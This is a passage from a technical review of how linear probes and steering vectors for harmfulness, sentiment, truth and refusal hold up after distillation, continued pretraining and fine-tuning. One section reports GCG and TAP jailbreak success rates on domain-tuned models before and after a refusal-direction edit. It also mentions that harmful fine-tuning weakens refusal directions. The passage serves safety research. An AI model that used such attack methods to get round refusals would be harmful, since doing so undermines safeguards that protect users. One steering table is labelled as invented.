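| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Instruction-tuned | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Instruction-tuned | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° | 0.99 |

The harmfulness direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. In the distilled models, the probe kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts. In the instruction-tuned models, it sometimes kept more than predicted and sometimes less.

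The change in AUC slightly overstates how well the probe transferred, because harmful and safe prompts became easier to separate in every successor. The transferred probe's AUC was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than that of the successor's own probe, which is still a small loss.

These figures are less certain than they appear. For the distilled successor of Qwen2.5-Math, the 95% interval for the change in AUC is about −0.045 to +0.039. Tsatsos warns that even this interval is too narrow, because any two of the eight training sets share six of their seven groups. The agreement between four families is better evidence than any single row.

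To test whether distillation affected the harmfulness direction in particular, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Most came from arbitrary divisions of the prompt groups, and the rest from features such as whether a prompt was long or began with "How". Distillation rotated the harmfulness direction about as much as the arbitrary ones, slightly more in three model families and slightly less in the Qwen2.5-Math family. The direction for prompt length rotated further than the harmfulness direction in all four. A rotation of 30° to 35° therefore seems to be a general effect of distillation on directions.

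Distillation changed these models substantially. The average cosine between a distilled model's activations and those of its starting model was 0.79 to 0.96, depending on the family. In a preliminary run, models trained only by reinforcement learning had cosines of at least 0.9998, and the probe's AUC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos dropped them from the main study because they had changed too little to show whether a probe survives change. But even the distillation was small compared with the continued pretraining of Code Llama or Qwen2.5-Math.

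Harmfulness remained linearly decodable in Qwen2.5-Math after more than a trillion tokens of mathematical training, with an AUC of 0.878 for separating unsafe from safe prompts. The study has no score for the general Qwen2.5-7B, so it is unclear whether math training weakened this separation.

### How much of harmfulness the probe reads

Tsatsos also tested the probes on 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign ones that sound harmful, all from OR-Bench. Other researchers wrote these prompts by a different method. The probes did much worse on them, even in the models he had trained the probes on, with AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840. Moving the probes to the successors changed the AUC by −0.015 to +0.053.

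That again looks like successful transfer, but the gap between the transferred probe and each model's own probe is larger than on XSTest. In the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the transferred probe performed better than in the base models, but its AUC was still about 0.06 below that of a probe trained on the tuned model. Testing only on XSTest would underestimate the gain from retraining the probe.

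Comparing the probes with a classifier that used only short character sequences from the prompt gives a sense of how much the activations add. On XSTest, the classifier had an AUC of 0.728, and the base models' probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, its AUC was 0.640, and the probes beat it by 0.03 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 0.20. The probes are probably detecting alarming language in part. Such a feature could survive further training fairly easily, since any language model has to represent which words are in the prompt.

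The false-alarm rates were less reassuring than the AUC. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes and threshold flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts. Shire and Kim found the same combination of a steady AUC and a failing threshold in most of their comparisons. A developer who reused one of these probes on a reasoning model would have had to recalibrate it.

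Results for harmfulness don't necessarily carry over to refusal. Tsatsos found that the harmfulness direction rotated by 24° (a cosine of 0.91) between Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version. Du and colleagues found a very low cosine between the refusal directions of the same two models, even though both studies computed their directions as the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts.

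Several differences in method could explain this. Tsatsos used one layer and the same tokens in both models, and rescaled the coordinates. Du and colleagues searched all layers and token positions for the vector that best controlled refusal, so their directions may come from different layers or positions in the two models. Their harmful and harmless prompts also differ from each other much more in subject and wording than those in XSTest. Evidently, a direction that shows whether a request is harmful can remain while the model learns to base refusal on a different one.

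### Sentiment has only indirect evidence

The idea of a single sentiment direction comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023). In a range of models, they found one direction that separates positive text from negative text. They also showed that models use this direction. When they removed it from the activations, a model classifying film reviews lost 76% of its accuracy above chance.

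Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction at commas alone. The models had stored the sentiment of the preceding words at punctuation marks, which have no sentiment of their own. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif. A sentiment probe may therefore work less well on code or clinical notes, where punctuation follows other conventions. Training on billions of tokens of code could also change what a model stores at a comma, since commas in code usually separate arguments in a function call. No published study has tested either effect.

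Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on transfer in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They trained sentiment probes on 100 film reviews from SST-2 in each of 11 instruction-tuned models and transferred them between all pairs. For each pair, they first fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's on unlabelled text, then used the map to transfer the probe rather than applying it unchanged.

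| Text used to fit the map | Accuracy of moved sentiment probe |
|---|---|
| 5,400 general questions | 81.7% |
| The same questions and 256 film reviews | 89.6% |
| The same questions and 256 Yelp reviews | 88.6% |
| 600 school mathematics questions | 57.5% |
| For comparison: the receiving model's own probe | 89.5% |

When the text used to fit the map included reviews, the moved probe was as good as a new one, even between unrelated families. The method also worked between base and instruction-tuned models. If sentiment has such a similar form in models that share no weights, continued pretraining is unlikely to make it undecodable. But the result doesn't show that sentiment stays in the same coordinates, because the map corrects any rotation before the probe is applied. The mathematics row suggests that text from the new domain may not be enough to repair a probe, since the mathematics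 questions apparently contain too little sentiment to show how the two models' sentiment directions correspond.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) took vectors for 171 emotions from instruction-tuned models of three sizes and applied the same vectors to each tuned model and its base. It measured each vector's average cosine similarity with activations on 500 neutral dialogues. The averages from the tuned and base models correlated at 0.997 or higher at every size.

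This number is weaker evidence than it appears. If the average activation is much the same in both models, each emotion's average reading will be too, whether or not the vectors still separate angry texts from calm ones. The comparison also used only neutral text, and it applied vectors from the tuned model to the base model, the reverse of the usual practice.

Zhang and colleagues also measured CKA on SST-2 reviews and found that descendants of Llama 2 resembled it far more than unrelated models did. This is at best indirect evidence that sentiment probes survive adaptation, because CKA does not change when representations are rotated, and the reviews differ in subject, length and style as well as sentiment.

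A single direction may not be enough to describe sentiment, even in one model. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility with pairs of texts that describe the same event with opposite sentiment, in different kinds of usage. If the model's representation of sentiment varies with usage, continued pretraining could preserve the direction found in film reviews while changing the one found in code reviews.

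### When the words mean something else

An adapted model mostly receives text from its own field, and ordinary associations can mislead there.

| Text | Usual association | Meaning in the field |
|---|---|---|
| "Biopsy negative for malignancy" | "Negative" is bad | The test found no cancer |
| "Blood cultures positive" | "Positive" is good | There are bacteria in the blood |
| "Kill all child processes" | Violence | End the programs that another program started |
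| "Use aggressive inlining" | Hostility | Copy more functions into the code that calls them |

These examples are illustrative, and only testing would show how a given probe scores them. But the OR-Bench results make false alarms on the third one plausible. A probe that relies on alarming language could also miss a harmful request phrased in neutral words, such as one for a script that records keystrokes and uploads them.

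The best measurements of this problem come from probes for whether medical statements are true. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) kept the model and the probe fixed and changed only the text. They used four general instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, none adapted to medicine. They took 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam from the MedQA dataset and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model then rewrote every pair four ways, as textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinical note and casual internet English.

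Probes trained on the textbook versions had an average AUC of 0.775 on new textbook examples. The table shows how much their AUC dropped on other text.

| Change in the test text | Average fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialties absent from training | 0.03 |
| Other writing styles | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, an Indian entrance exam | 0.21 |

Clinical notes were the hardest style in all four models. Training on all four styles helped, and raised the AUC on clinical notes by more than 0.12 in two of the models. The probes' fall on MedMCQA, to AUCs of 0.52 to 0.60, was harder to explain. Rewriting the questions in MedQA's format made no difference, and Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were constructed.

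Thresholds were even less stable. In one model, the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00, depending on the style.

Except for the change of specialty, each of these changes in text lowered probe performance more than moving a harmfulness probe to a new model did in Tsatsos's tests. The comparison is rough because the studies concern different concepts, but it shows how easily the effect of a change in text could be mistaken for damage from continued pretraining.

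Suppose a truth probe has an AUC of 0.90 on encyclopedia sentences in the base model and 0.77 on clinical notes after continued pretraining on biomedicine. If its AUC on the same notes in the base model is 0.79, the change of text accounts for 0.11 of the fall and the training for 0.02. Without the base model's score on the notes, the whole 0.13 would look like an effect of the training.

The reverse mistake is to test only on general prose. Replay keeps training the adapted model on general prose, but most of the training changes how it processes text from the new field. So a sentiment probe on Code Llama could work on film reviews but fail on comments in source code. No published result settles whether this happens.

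A changed score on specialist text can also be an improvement. A general model might partly treat "negative" in a biopsy report as bad news, while a biomedical model might have learned that it is good news. The sentiment score would then rise even though the sentiment direction hadn't moved, and a measure of drift on unlabelled notes couldn't distinguish this from damage. Labels can, but someone has to decide whether they record tone or outcome. The biopsy report is neutral in tone but good news for the patient, so a probe for tone should score it differently from a probe for outcome.

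## Steering vectors on adapted models

Two studies come close to testing an old steering vector on a model adapted by continued pretraining. When Sinii and colleagues moved vectors from Qwen2.5 into Qwen2.5-Math, the vectors gave about a third of the benefit that the Math models' own vectors gave. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took the refusal direction from a chat model and amplified it in law and finance versions of that model. This made both versions harder to attack, though against one type of attack the amplification helped them much less than it helped a medical fine-tune. Neither study covers sentiment or truth.

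### What steering needs that probing doesn't

A probe at layer 15 depends only on the layers up to that point, because they produce the activation it reads. A steering vector added at layer 15 also depends on every later layer, since those layers have to turn it into different words. For a vector $v$ at a small strength $\alpha$, the change in the model's next-token scores $y$ is approximately

$$\Delta y \approx \alpha\,J\,v$$

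where $J$ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation at that layer. $J$ describes how the later layers respond, and continued pretraining changes it. Suppose the later layers of a base model raise the score for words of praise by 1 for each unit of a sentiment coordinate, and those of the adapted model raise it by only 0.2. A sentiment probe would work exactly as before, but the steering vector would have a fifth of its old effect.

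In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared how two models respond to the same steering vectors for backtracking, where a model writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning it on R1's output. The researchers ran the same reasoning texts through both models and computed a backtracking vector from each at layer 10. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Either one made the reasoning model backtrack, with similar success, so the direction already existed in the base model. But neither vector made the base model backtrack.

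Continued pretraining raises the opposite concern, that later layers might stop responding to a direction they used before. Ward and colleagues' experiment shows that responses can change while a direction stays roughly in place, but it covers only one behaviour in one pair of models. Their vector was also a poor probe because it was often active when the model did not backtrack.

A single component can block much of a steering vector's effect. Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested them one at a time. At most layers before the last, a vector raised average math accuracy from 14% to between 35% and 40%, but at layers 23 and 24 accuracy rose only to 21%. They traced the problem to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, which rescales the residual stream before the rest of the layer processes it. A vector trained at the point just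 after this normalisation recovered most of the missing accuracy.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering edits into the weights of five chat models and found that ordinary fine-tuning could reverse much of the effect on behaviour while undoing less than 1% of the edit.

### Swapping vectors between general and math models

To test transfer, Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors on the base, Instruct and Math versions of Qwen2.5 at two sizes, then added each version's vectors to the other versions. They placed a vector at every layer and trained all the vectors together by reinforcement learning, keeping the model's weights fixed. A program checked the model's final answers to math problems, and training adjusted the vectors to make correct answers more likely.

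They measured average accuracy $A$ on six math benchmarks and scored each transfer as

$$s=\frac{A_{\text{transferred}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{own}}-A_{\text{none}}}$$

A score of 1 means the transferred vectors helped as much as the recipient's own, and 0 means they did not help. The accuracy columns give percentages with no vectors, with the transferred vectors and with the recipient's own vectors, in that order.

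| Recipient | Vectors from | Score, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Score, 1.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Base | 0.32 | 14.3, 23.4, 42.8 | 0.36 | 11.3, 19.5, 34.1 |
| Math | Instruct | 0.05 | 14.3, 15.8, 42.8 | 0.21 | 11.3, 16.1, 34.1 |
| Base | Math | 0.74 | 12.0, 30.0, 36.4 | 0.32 | 0.5, 7.6, 22.7 |
| Base | Instruct | 0.36 | 12.0, 20.8, 36.4 | 0.38 | 0.5, 9.0, 22.7 |
| Instruct | Base | 0.55 | 35.8, 37.5, 38.9 | 0.94 | 13.4, 23.2, 23.8 |
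| Instruct | Math | −0.34 | 35.8, 34.8, 38.9 | 0.31 | 13.4, 16.6, 23.8 |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that the directions behind better math performance are largely preserved under fine-tuning and instruction tuning. The transfers from base to Instruct models give this some support, with scores of 0.55 and 0.94 for Qwen2.5 and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. But only the Math models went through continued pretraining, and on those the base vectors lost about two thirds of the available gain at both sizes. It would be fairer to call the directions partly preserved in the Math models.

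Math vectors scored much higher in the 7B base model, at 0.74, but the same transfer scored only 0.32 at 1.5B. The 7B score is also more than twice the score for transferring base vectors to the Math model at that size. The angle between two directions is the same for both directions of transfer, so rotation alone would not obviously explain why their scores differ so much. The two models may respond differently to the same vector, or the base model may have been easier to improve.

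Some scores make small differences look large. The 7B Instruct model was already good at these problems, and its own vectors added only 3.1 points, so the score of −0.34 is a loss of 1 point and the score of 0.55 is a gain of 1.7 points. The 7B base model's accuracy without vectors had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points across seeds. Shifting that accuracy by one standard deviation could lower the score of 0.74 to 0.65 or raise it to 0.79.

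The Llama result depends on the prompt format. Sinii and colleagues got the 0.74 when they gave the Instruct model the base model's template. With a template that used the Instruct model's chat markers, the Instruct model's own vectors raised accuracy from 11.8% to 26.1%, but with the base model's vectors it was 11.7%. The transfer disappeared even though the Instruct model's weights were the same in both tests.

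It is also unclear how much of the transferred gain came from better mathematics. The accuracies in the table come from sampling, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Without any vectors, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 24.8% when it always picked the most likely token, slightly more than the 23.4% it reached by sampling with the base vectors. The base vectors might therefore have helped mainly by making the output less random.

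A steering vector could also transfer because the two models share formatting habits. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap to full training, and it mainly made the answer begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Both models could benefit from such an opening even if continued pretraining had changed how they represent mathematical reasoning.

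These vectors were trained together and act at every layer, so a mismatch at one layer could disrupt the layers after it. A typical vector for sentiment, truth or harmfulness comes from labelled text and usually acts at only one layer. Training on mathematics probably changes how a model solves problems more than how it represents the tone of a review. A sentiment vector could therefore transfer to Qwen2.5-Math better than these did, but nobody appears to have published that test.

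### An earlier transfer between chat models

Older evidence is more favourable, but it involves much less further training. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained vectors at layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat for traits such as seeking power or wealth. They used pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the trait and the other its opposite. They trained each vector so that adding it would make the first answer more likely and subtracting it would make the second more likely. They then added the vectors unchanged to two related models.

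Cao and colleagues transferred steering vectors to two fine-tuned models, and the vectors steered both. Vicuna 1.5 had been fine-tuned from Llama 2 on user conversations by other developers. Llama2-Chinese-7b-Chat is a LoRA fine-tune on Chinese instructions, and vectors trained on English answers also worked on it with Chinese questions. It is a different model from the Chinese-LLaMA-2 in the truth-probe tests. Cao and colleagues did not compare the transferred vectors with vectors trained on these two models, so their results don't show how much weaker, if at all, the transferred ones were.

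### Refusal directions after domain tuning

Most of the recent studies of safety directions in specialised models use small fine-tunes. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three models during instruction fine-tuning and found that it drifted throughout, most of all early on. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) studied a set of refusal directions in a Llama 3.1 8B chat model during harmful fine-tuning. As the model became less safe, harmful prompts activated the original directions less, and directions re-estimated from the new checkpoints moved away from the original ones.

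The training method also matters. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), supervised fine-tuning caused the largest and fastest changes in aligned behaviour, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused smaller ones. The behaviours that changed most also had the largest changes in related internal features. This last finding is a correlation, and the experiments used task adaptation, not continued pretraining on billions of tokens.

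Medical fine-tuning doesn't reliably make a model more or less safe. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 medical fine-tunes with their general counterparts on 270 harmful instructions to a hospital robot. The medical models' responses violated medical ethics 3.4 percentage points less often on average, a difference easily explained by chance. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. These results measure behaviour, so they don't show whether a refusal direction moved.

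A safety direction extracted before modest fine-tuning can still be useful afterward. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, extracted one from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and applied it to eight related models as a small, removable weight update. These models' safety scores were on average 4.9 points below the Instruct model's, and the update raised them by about 8.5 points with little change in general ability or unnecessary refusals. The eight include the plain pretrained model, which was never instruction-tuned; without it, the average deficit is 3.1 points. In a second family, based on Qwen3-1.7B, safety gains came with larger losses in helpfulness or general ability.

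Chhabra and colleagues' law and finance models are closer to the cases of interest because Cheng, Huang and Wei created both through continued pretraining on domain text that they had rewritten as reading-comprehension exercises. The medical version of Llama 2 was instruction-tuned. Chhabra and colleagues do not describe how the two Gemma variants were trained.

In each variant, they edited the weights of one layer to amplify the original chat model's refusal direction, mainly when a prompt appeared harmful. Unlike adding a fixed steering vector, this edit works only if some of the old signal is already present. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after the edit. GCG attacks append an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, and TAP attacks use another language model to reword it.

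| Variant | Further training | Successful GCG attacks | Successful TAP attacks | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, medical | Instruction tuning | 31% to 6% | 22% to 0% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2 chat, law | Continued pretraining | 66% to 43% | 58% to 0% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 2 chat, finance | Continued pretraining | 62% to 47% | 28% to 0% | +0.1 points |
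| Gemma 2, medical | Not stated | 36% to 0% | 36% to 0% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2, finance | Not stated | 66% to 1% | 8% to 10% | +1.3 points |

The old direction evidently still had an effect after continued pretraining on law and finance, but it cut successful GCG attacks by only about a third in the law model and a quarter in the finance model, compared with four fifths in the medical model. This gap can't yet be attributed to continued pretraining, because the models also differ in domain, initial vulnerability and the strength of the edit.

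Chhabra and colleagues also re-extracted the refusal direction from each variant, choosing the layer and token position where it controlled refusal best. In the original Llama 2 chat model, this was layer 14 and the last token of the prompt. It was layer 13 in the medical variant and layer 12 in the other two, and in all three the best token came earlier in the prompt. Some of this movement could be noise, because they made each choice using only 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

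They then examined the medical variant more closely and found that harmful and harmless prompts had become harder to separate at layer 13, even along a newly computed difference of means. The layer also added about a quarter less refusal signal to the residual stream. Almost none of this loss came from changes in the layer's own weights, so its inputs from earlier layers must have changed, and checking only the steered layer's weights would not have revealed the problem.

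The chat model's direction worked better than the medical variant's own. In a preliminary test with a simpler edit at layer 13, the chat model's direction cut successful GCG attacks from 31% to 4%, while the variant's own direction cut them to 25%. Using the chat model's direction at its original layer, 14, cut them to 20%. Chhabra and colleagues attribute the advantage of the chat model's direction to how selectively the edit amplified it on harmful prompts at the last token before the answer. An adapted model's own steering vector is therefore a useful comparison but not necessarily an upper limit, particularly if it comes from a different token position.

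### Varying the strength

A steering vector that has no effect at one strength may work at another. The old vector may need a higher strength in the adapted model if the model's activations are longer, its later layers respond less strongly, or the concept direction has rotated. Ward and colleagues found that their backtracking vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, so a test that used only small strengths could have missed its effect.

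If the best layer for steering has changed, the steering strength has to account for that change. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) scales a vector by the average norm of the residual stream at each layer.

A dose-response test adds the vector at a range of strengths, from zero up to the point where the text breaks down, and measures the target behaviour and fluency at each strength. The table shows invented results for a sentiment vector in an adapted model.

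| Strength, as a fraction of activation length | Positive reviews, old vector | Coherent text, old vector | Positive reviews, own vector | Coherent text, own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 99% | 72% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 97% | 88% | 97% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 40% | 60% | 15% |

At a strength of 0.1, the old vector adds 4 points and the model's own vector adds 22, a transfer score of 0.18. Now suppose the researcher uses the best strength for each vector that keeps at least 95% of the text coherent. The old vector then adds 32 points at 0.4 and the model's own vector adds 38 at 0.2, a score of 0.84. Sinii and colleagues report one strength for each set of vectors, so their scores for the Math models could understate what the base vectors can do.

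Measuring only the target behaviour can make a harmful amount of steering look successful. When Chhabra and colleagues tried a standard method that adds a fixed refusal vector, the share of harmless requests refused rose by 89 to 99 percentage points across the five variants. Those models would have looked extremely safe on a test that used only harmful requests. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait", so a broken model that repeated "wait" endlessly would get the highest possible score.

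General benchmarks help, but they don't replace checking the generated text. Cao and colleagues found that four of their vectors left Llama 2 chat's accuracy on MMLU between 45.4% and 46.0% at strengths from −1 to 1. MMLU uses multiple-choice questions, so it may not reveal problems in longer answers. For a code or math model, it would also make sense to check whether the steered output still runs or reaches the right answer, because a vector could damage the skill the model was adapted for while leaving its prose fluent.

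A random vector of the same length is a useful control. Ward and colleagues found that even random noise made their reasoning model write "Wait" more often, although their backtracking vector had a much larger effect.

The strength should be chosen on different prompts from those used for the final result, because trying many settings on the same prompts favours settings that do well by chance. The best setting can differ a lot between models. Chhabra and colleagues, for example, edited the attention weights with a strength of 0.01 in the Gemma variants and 0.07 to 0.1 in the Llama variants.

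Transfer scores mean little when the recipient's own vector has almost no effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports such a case in Gemma 3 4B, where near-zero results on one dataset meant there was little effect to transfer. Cosine similarities between vectors cannot replace these scores. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector from one dataset worked on another even though it was not aligned with the other datasets' vectors. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned but had no effect.

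If the old vector fails at every strength that leaves the text coherent and a new one works, the old direction probably no longer fits the adapted model. A learned map between the two models' activations may still be able to convert it, as *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) does for models of different sizes. If the new vector fails as well, the later layers may have stopped using that direction, or the extraction method may not suit the adapted model.

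## Whether re-warming the learning rate increases drift

Re-warming probably makes concept directions drift further, but the arXiv searches found no experiment that varied the peak learning rate of continued pretraining and tracked a concept direction. There is indirect evidence that higher rates do more damage, since they worsen a model's predictions more on the kind of text it was trained on before. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, that the time representations took to degrade in a small synthetic system shrank with the square of the learning rate. However, weights also rotate without re-warming, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that a probe will survive.

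### Why developers raise the rate again

Pretraining often ends with the learning rate at about a tenth of its peak. Small steps help the model settle but slow its learning of a new domain. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off, mostly with a 405-million-parameter model. The researchers pretrained it on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then trained it on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a deduplicated version of RedPajama, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Neither is a specialised domain, though they present the German run as a guide to large shifts such as a new programming language.

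One run kept the learning rate constant at the final pretraining value of $3\times10^{-5}$. Others re-warmed it to $1.5\times10^{-4}$, $3\times10^{-4}$ or $6\times10^{-4}$ and then decayed it again. The constant low rate caused the least forgetting of the Pile but also the least learning of German. The re-warmed runs learned both new datasets clearly better. Among them, a higher peak rate led to slightly more learning and slightly more forgetting.

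After 50 billion tokens, the losses were similar whether the warm-up took 0% or 2% of the run. A developer can therefore limit forgetting by lowering the peak learning rate, but not by reaching the same peak more slowly.

### The loss rises even on familiar text

Ibrahim and colleagues also re-warmed the learning rate while continuing to train on the Pile, to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of new data. With a peak of $3\times10^{-4}$, validation loss on the Pile rose by 0.1, which means the model gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on average. With the same schedule on SlimPajama, the loss rose by 0.35, or about 30% less probability.

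With a peak of $6\times10^{-4}$, the rises were 0.2 and 0.45. Switching to SlimPajama added 0.25 at both peaks, so the learning rate and the new data seem to have contributed separately in these runs, but each setting was run only once.

These figures are the highest points on the loss curves. At the end of training on all 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, with a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, loss on the Pile was 0.27 above its starting value.

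Loss can rise on familiar text without the model having lost any particular knowledge. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) uses an earlier formula for the loss when the data don't change:

$$L = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

$S_1$ is the sum of all learning rates so far, and $S_2$ is a term that grows when the rate falls. The other symbols are fitted constants. Re-warming reduces $S_2$, so the predicted loss rises. The predicted loss falls again as $S_1$ grows and the rate decays. Some of the 0.1 rise may therefore come from temporarily losing the benefit of a low rate.

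### Replay

Replay was the main remedy Ibrahim and colleagues tested. They kept the total token count fixed, so each replayed token replaced a new one. The table shows the final losses of the 405-million-parameter model, whose loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the second stage. All runs re-warmed the learning rate to $3\times10^{-4}$.

| Share of Pile text in the new mixture | Pile loss after SlimPajama | SlimPajama loss | Pile loss after German | German loss |
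|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |

Replaying 1% old text removed two thirds of the forgetting after SlimPajama and about half of it after German, and barely reduced the new learning. The German run needed much more replay to get close to the original loss. Results were similar for a 10-billion-parameter model trained on SlimPajama, where 5% replay cut the final rise in Pile loss from 0.23 to 0.04.

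Replay also seems to reduce the forgetting caused by high learning rates. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6-million-parameter models on English, then trained them on Spanish at different rates until they all reached the same Spanish loss. Higher rates caused more forgetting of English without replay, but with replay a model could train quickly at a high rate and forget little.

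### Schedules that avoid re-warming

Ibrahim and colleagues call the other remedy an infinite learning rate schedule. The rate warms up once, then falls to a moderate value and stays there. To get a finished model, developers copy the current model and quickly decay the copy's learning rate. When new data arrive, they return to the checkpoint from before that decay and continue at the constant rate.

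They tested these schedules only on three slices of the same dataset, where all schedules performed about equally well. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) added a change of domain by training a 570-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of general web text and then 100 billion tokens of code. The usual schedule re-warmed the learning rate to $3\times10^{-4}$, while the infinite schedules held it at $1\times10^{-4}$ or $2\times10^{-4}$.

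Both infinite schedules reduced forgetting of the web text. The lower constant rate reduced it most but gave slightly worse results on code, where the higher rate nearly matched the usual schedule. Without replay, the infinite schedules raised average accuracy on general language benchmarks by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Replay, with old text as half of the training mixture, raised it by 6 to 8 points under every schedule.

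It is unclear how much of the schedules' benefit came from avoiding re-warming, because they also had a lower peak learning rate during the code stage. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that lower peaks reduce forgetting.

The same paper includes a test of representations, in image models rather than language models. The models trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, then on pictures of places and finally on satellite images. After each stage, a new linear classifier was fitted to the model's features. Without replay, ImageNet accuracy fell from about 60% to 33.4% with the usual schedule and 36.4% with the infinite one. With replay, it fell to 54.4% and 57.5% respectively.

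Each model was tested with probes trained on its own activations, so the result suggests that the learning-rate schedule can affect how much a linear classifier can recover. Probes trained before continued pretraining could have failed much sooner.

Avoiding re-warming also affects which model a probe should be trained on. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 began its 6 trillion tokens of further training from a DeepSeek-V2 checkpoint whose learning rate had not yet decayed. If a researcher trains a probe on a fully decayed version of DeepSeek-V2 and applies it to the code model, they are comparing two branches of the same training run, and part of the difference could come from the decay in the first branch.

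### What these losses leave open

None of these language experiments measured concept directions. Loss can rise while a direction stays in place, for example because a higher learning rate makes the output layer less precise. Activations can also move a long way without raising the loss, as Wu's results on math problems showed. The German run with 50% replay ended close to its original Pile loss, but its sentiment direction could have turned by 40° or not at all.

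*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) comes closer to the question, though it studies supervised fine-tuning. It hypothesizes that low rates leave pretrained features nearly in place and high rates overwrite some of them. It measures this by comparing the main directions of variation in the activations before and after fine-tuning. Unlike CKA, this comparison can detect a rotation, but both can miss a concept that accounts for little variance. Models preserved less of the base model's knowledge when their features drifted more.

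### Luo and colleagues' artificial grammar

Luo and colleagues used an artificial grammar so they would know exactly what a model should represent. A sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair, further rules replace each member of the pair, and after four rounds the sequence has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol has six interchangeable rules in each round, which work like synonyms because they give different ways of writing the same hidden symbol.

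The researchers trained transformers with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token, then continued training them on sequences that used only three of each symbol's six rules. This second stage, which they call fine-tuning, resembles continued pretraining on a narrower body of text in that it changes all the weights, keeps the next-token objective and includes no replay.

The share of deleted rules in generated text quickly fell from about half to almost zero, but the representations lasted much longer. When the researchers replaced a kept rule in the input with a deleted synonym, the activation used to predict the last token stayed nearly the same, so the model still treated the two as equivalent. The two activations separated only after orders of magnitude more training.

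They repeated the experiment at constant rates of $3\times10^{-5}$, $1\times10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$. With the Adam optimiser, each update has a typical size of about $\eta$, the learning rate. If successive updates push a weight the same way, it moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their signs are random, they partly cancel and it moves about $\eta\sqrt t$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore

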